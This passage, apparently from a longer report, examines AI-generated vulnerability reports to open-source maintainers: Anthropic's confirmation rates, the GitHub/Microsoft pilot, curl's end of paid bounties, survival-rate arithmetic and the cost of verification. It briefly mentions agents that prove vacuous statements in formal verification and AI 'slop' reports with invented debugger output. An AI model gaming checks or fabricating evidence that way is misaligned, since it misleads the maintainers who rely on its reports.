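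| Patch the Planet, first week | not given | number not given; Trail of Bits engineers | 64 pull requests and 51 public issues, plus private reports | 37 pull requests merged, 19 issues closed with a fix |
| Forescout | 312, without duplicates | 312, by its researchers, who confirmed 99 | not given | not given |
| Ethereum Foundation | not given | number not given; its security team | not given | one public example |

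The six firms that check Anthropic's candidates reproduce each problem, decide whether it is a real bug, rate its severity and write the report. They confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 candidates they reviewed. Anthropic prioritizes findings that look critical or highly severe, so the rate may not hold for the other 31,590. Anthropic also counts a finding as a true positive if somebody had already reported the bug, or if the maintainers are unlikely to fix it because attackers can't normally reach the code. It acknowledges that the firms may make mistakes, and considers the number of patches a more reliable but slower measure.

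The models were less accurate at rating severity than at identifying real vulnerabilities. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* gives Anthropic's May figures for 1,752 findings that the models rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 1,587 (91%) as real, but only 1,094 (62%) as high or critical. A maintainer who prioritized all of these findings would have been wrong about 38% of them.

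Many confirmed findings also wait a long time. Of the 6,009 the firms confirmed, only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by November. Anthropic blames limited capacity for the delay, though some of the unsent findings are duplicates that don't need reporting. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, warns that other researchers will probably find many of the same bugs during the wait, and attackers may find them too.

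Anthropic sends other findings straight to maintainers without the outside check. By October it had sent nearly 5,000 to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The total for November 2 is lower, at 3,225, because Anthropic stopped counting many reported findings that turned out to duplicate its others, along with some it had withdrawn, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Some maintainers probably received the same bug more than once.

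Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings among the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger. He thinks this casts doubt on the 94.2%. His counts and the 94.2% can both be right, since Anthropic includes duplicates among its true positives. But a maintainer would care more about the share of reports that contain something new, which Anthropic doesn't publish.

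Garrity also found only 217 fixed weaknesses in the ledger, while the dashboard counts 629 patches. His other categories imply 5,083 reports, close to the dashboard's 5,087, so the difference in fixes probably comes from patched weaknesses whose details Anthropic is still keeping private.

GitHub and Microsoft sent far fewer reports, and people checked every one. According to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, a Microsoft model called MAI Cyber did the first scan, and GitHub Security Lab removed the duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each problem by hand and worked out a fix before anyone contacted the maintainers. This took about two days per project on average. The six projects included the web framework Express and ImageMagick, a widely used image-processing program.

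Maintainers had fixed 56% of the weaknesses reported in the pilot by mid-November, compared with 12% of those that Anthropic had reported. The pilot's reports came with suggested fixes, and all six projects had received support from a GitHub fund, so the higher rate doesn't mean that the reports were more accurate. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library in the pilot, said that finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depended on the maintainers' limited time.

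The figures for Patch the Planet measure accuracy even less well, because many of the pull requests don't fix a vulnerability. Some add automated checks to python.org's build process, and others add features that maintainers had wanted for a while. The response from the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, is better evidence of accuracy. After Trail of Bits privately reported a group of weaknesses, they wrote and merged eight fixes of their own within hours, which strongly suggests that they believed the findings.

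### Reading a survival rate

Forescout's researchers confirmed 32% of their candidates, and Cloudflare's first system passed 58%. It is tempting to read such a *survival rate*, the share of candidates that get through the checks, as a grade for the tool. But the rate depends on three quantities at once. Let *p* be the share of candidates that are real, *r* the share of real ones that the verifier keeps, and *a* the share of false ones that it wrongly accepts. Then

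survival rate = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *a*

Very different tools can produce the same result. In these invented cases, each tool proposes 1,000 candidates and 100 survive:

| Tool | Real candidates proposed | Real ones kept | Real ones lost | False ones kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless proposer, perfect verifier | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Good proposer, much too strict verifier | 500 | 100 | 400 | 0 |
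| Good proposer, verifier that picks at random | 500 | 50 | 450 | 50 |

The maintainers would soon notice the tool with the random verifier, because half its reports would be false. They couldn't tell the other two tools apart, because they never see the rejected candidates. They also learn nothing about weaknesses the proposer overlooked, which the calculation doesn't include.

How many findings survive checking also depends on the code under test. Baxevanis reports that almost none survive on mature, heavily audited code, while more survive on code that fewer people have examined. He withholds his team's numbers because he argues they would reflect the target more than the method. He regards a thorough search that finds nothing as a useful result, but this requires other evidence that the verifier keeps real findings, since a verifier that rejects everything would produce the same empty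 list.

A high survival rate can be misleading too, because candidates sometimes pass for the wrong reason. Baxevanis's team accepts a candidate only if it comes with a self-contained program that reproduces the failure on the real code for someone who didn't write it. Three kinds of false success kept coming up:

- The program crashes only in a debug build, a version with extra checks that developers use for testing. In the version that users run, the number that caused the crash wraps around to a small value and nothing crashes.
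- The proof constructs an internal value by hand that no outside input could produce, because earlier code rejects it.
- In formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program has some property, the agent proves a statement that is true whatever the code does.

The team therefore also asks whether a real attacker could reach the weakness in a normal configuration, and how much the attack would cost compared with the damage it would do to the network. A person makes the final decision. One finding that passed was a flaw in libp2p, software that Ethereum's computers use to communicate. The flaw let an outsider crash a program remotely, and the maintainers have fixed it.

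Even a fix doesn't prove that a finding was real. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* describes a proposed change to OpenSC, a library for smart cards. The change replaced strcat, a C function for joining pieces of text, partly because scanners flagged it. Eli Schwartz, who brought up the change on a security mailing list, thought it was meant to reduce automated reports, not to remove a danger. A count of merged fixes would include such a change.

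### curl after the end of its bug bounty

For years, the curl project paid rewards for vulnerability reports through HackerOne. By mid-2025, according to slides from GitHub, about 20% of the submissions were "AI slop", fluent reports with no substance, and only about 5% were legitimate. Stenberg (2026), in an October talk titled *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, examines one slop report. The function it identified as faulty did not exist, the crash it described did not happen, and the debugger output offered as proof was made up.

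At the start of February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards and left HackerOne. It tried receiving reports through GitHub and by email, but returned to HackerOne within the month, still without rewards. According to SRLabs, it returned because it needed to discuss reports without notifications leaking the details, to label bad reports and ban people who kept sending them, and to publish invalid reports while making clear they were invalid.

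The invented reports then nearly disappeared. In April, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem. More reports were arriving than before, and a larger share of them turned out to be vulnerabilities than in 2024. Ending the rewards removed a reason to send junk, but AI models were also improving quickly, so it is hard to know how much of the change the new policy caused.

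By October, Stenberg was describing a different problem. The reports were well written and usually right about the code, but often wrong about security, because AI "is great at finding bugs" but still weak at understanding the context. Of the 45 reports from Anthropic's scanner in November, most were ordinary bugs and only five were vulnerabilities, which fits this description. An interim count in Infosecurity Magazine, after 34 reports, had six vulnerabilities, all of low severity. For curl, 91% of the scanner's reports were genuine bugs, close to the 94% that the outside firms confirmed in their own reviews. This suggests that the firms' high rate may depend a good deal on how they define a real finding, although curl is only one project and is unusually well tested.

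Good reports take longer to process than bad ones. A maintainer can reject an invented report after searching for the function it names and not finding it. If the bug is real, someone has to work out whether an attacker could use it, which Stenberg says takes hours to days. Once the team has confirmed a problem, fixing it is usually quick.

Curl has seen an increase in vulnerability reports, but no similar rise in ordinary bug reports or pull requests. So people are sending mostly ordinary bugs through the confidential channel, where only the small security team can deal with them. If people filed the same bugs as public issues, any volunteer could help.

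The effort finds real vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced that curl's October 14 release would fix 22 of them. One was significant enough that the project moved the release a few weeks earlier.

### Duplicates and the demand for a working proof

Better verification can't solve the problem of duplicate reports. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, called the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people keep finding the same things with the same tools. If ten people ran the same model on the same code and each reported the same real bug with a working proof, all ten reports would pass a perfect verifier, but nine would be useless to the maintainers.

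A reporter can't easily avoid submitting a duplicate, because vulnerability reports are private until a fix is out. The maintainers can see all of them, so they have to check for duplicates themselves. Trail of Bits considers this the easiest part. Simple AI tools that compare a new report with the open ones work well, especially if they look at which lines of code each report concerns. Filtering out false positives and correcting severity ratings are harder, and without guidance the models rate everything as critical.

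Torvalds wants people who send reports to read the documentation and write a patch, so that they add something to what the AI did. GitHub's bug bounty rules similarly require submitters to validate AI-assisted findings themselves and include a working proof of concept that demonstrates a concrete effect on security. GitHub also publishes a list of problems it doesn't count as vulnerabilities. It closes reports about those as "not applicable", which can lower the submitter's reputation score on HackerOne.

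This rule should stop most invented reports, but only if someone runs the proof. The slop report in Stenberg's talk included debugger output, all of it false. The rule is less effective against reports of bugs that aren't vulnerabilities, because proofs of those can work too. Models can now write proofs, so a proof no longer shows that a person spent much time on the report.

Requiring a running proof will also exclude some real weaknesses that are hard to demonstrate. SRLabs, a security consultancy, would accept a small program that reproduces the problem, a failing test, or an argument that traces a path from untrusted input to a sensitive operation. Accepting such arguments would let in more real findings, but also more false ones that sound convincing. A project with plenty of reviewers might accept that trade-off, but curl probably couldn't.

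### Who pays for the checking

Stenberg's talk includes an estimate from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about 9 cents per finding. Reviewing them would cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding, assuming a security engineer spent half an hour on each. Forescout's researchers were faster, taking about 80 hours to check 312 candidates, or about 15 minutes each, but their checking still took eight times as long as the automated analysis.

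An organisation that pays for both generating and checking candidates has a reason to produce fewer and better ones. Someone who scans another person's project pays only the 9 cents per report. With a $500 bounty, a report would be worth sending even with a 1 in 5,000 chance of being accepted. At that rate, maintainers who spent half an hour on each report would spend 2,500 hours for each one they accepted. Few reporters would do this deliberately, but an automated agent can do it without anyone intending it.

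Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that a popular project used to receive two or three security reports a week, and that some now get hundreds at once (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). Many of the senders can't answer questions about the flaw, so maintainers have to find any missing facts themselves.

Checking would usually take less time overall if the proposer's owner did it before sending reports to maintainers. According to an ImageMagick maintainer cited by 商傳媒, reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour on average, which matches Elastic's experience. Forescout's researchers checked 312 candidates in 80 hours and didn't confirm 213 of them. If Forescout had sent out all 312, maintainers would have spent roughly 107 to 213 hours on those 213 alone, at 30 minutes to an hour each.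 The comparison is rough, since maintainers can reject some false reports at a glance and some of the 213 may have been real.

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have all paid for such checks, but people can't check findings as fast as the models propose them. Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits how many findings it can report. It avoids that limit when it sends unchecked findings directly to maintainers and leaves the checking to them. Garrity objects that this shifts the burden onto the people the programme promised to help. Maintainers who ask for unchecked findings have accepted that burden, and most of the findings for curl were genuine bugs. But Anthropic also sends findings directly for other reasons, according to its dashboard.

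Outside money can cover part of the cost. ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports* says a GitHub fund is adding $5.5 million in cloud credits, training and other support. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel maintainer, says grants alone won't solve the problem and wants the Open Source Security Foundation to help projects sort their reports. Funding can pay an outside expert to reproduce a crash, but the expert may still have to ask a maintainer whether the behaviour is intentional.

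Maintainers can answer many of those questions once, before the scan. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects, describes in *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) how it scanned 230 repositories with Mythos 5 in August 2026. It first invited projects to write a *threat model*, a description of which parts matter, whom the software trusts and what is out of scope. Seventy-five project committees did so, and the foundation's security team checked each document against the code. Scans with a threat model cost about a fifth less than scans without one, because Mythos 5 didn't have to rediscover decisions the project had already documented.

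The foundation says that few of the findings were false, but it hasn't published counts. Trail of Bits saw a similar benefit with pyca, a group of Python encryption projects, whose security documentation greatly reduced the number of false candidates. Maintainers need time to write such documentation, but they can reuse it for every later scan, whereas a reply to one mistaken report helps only with that report.
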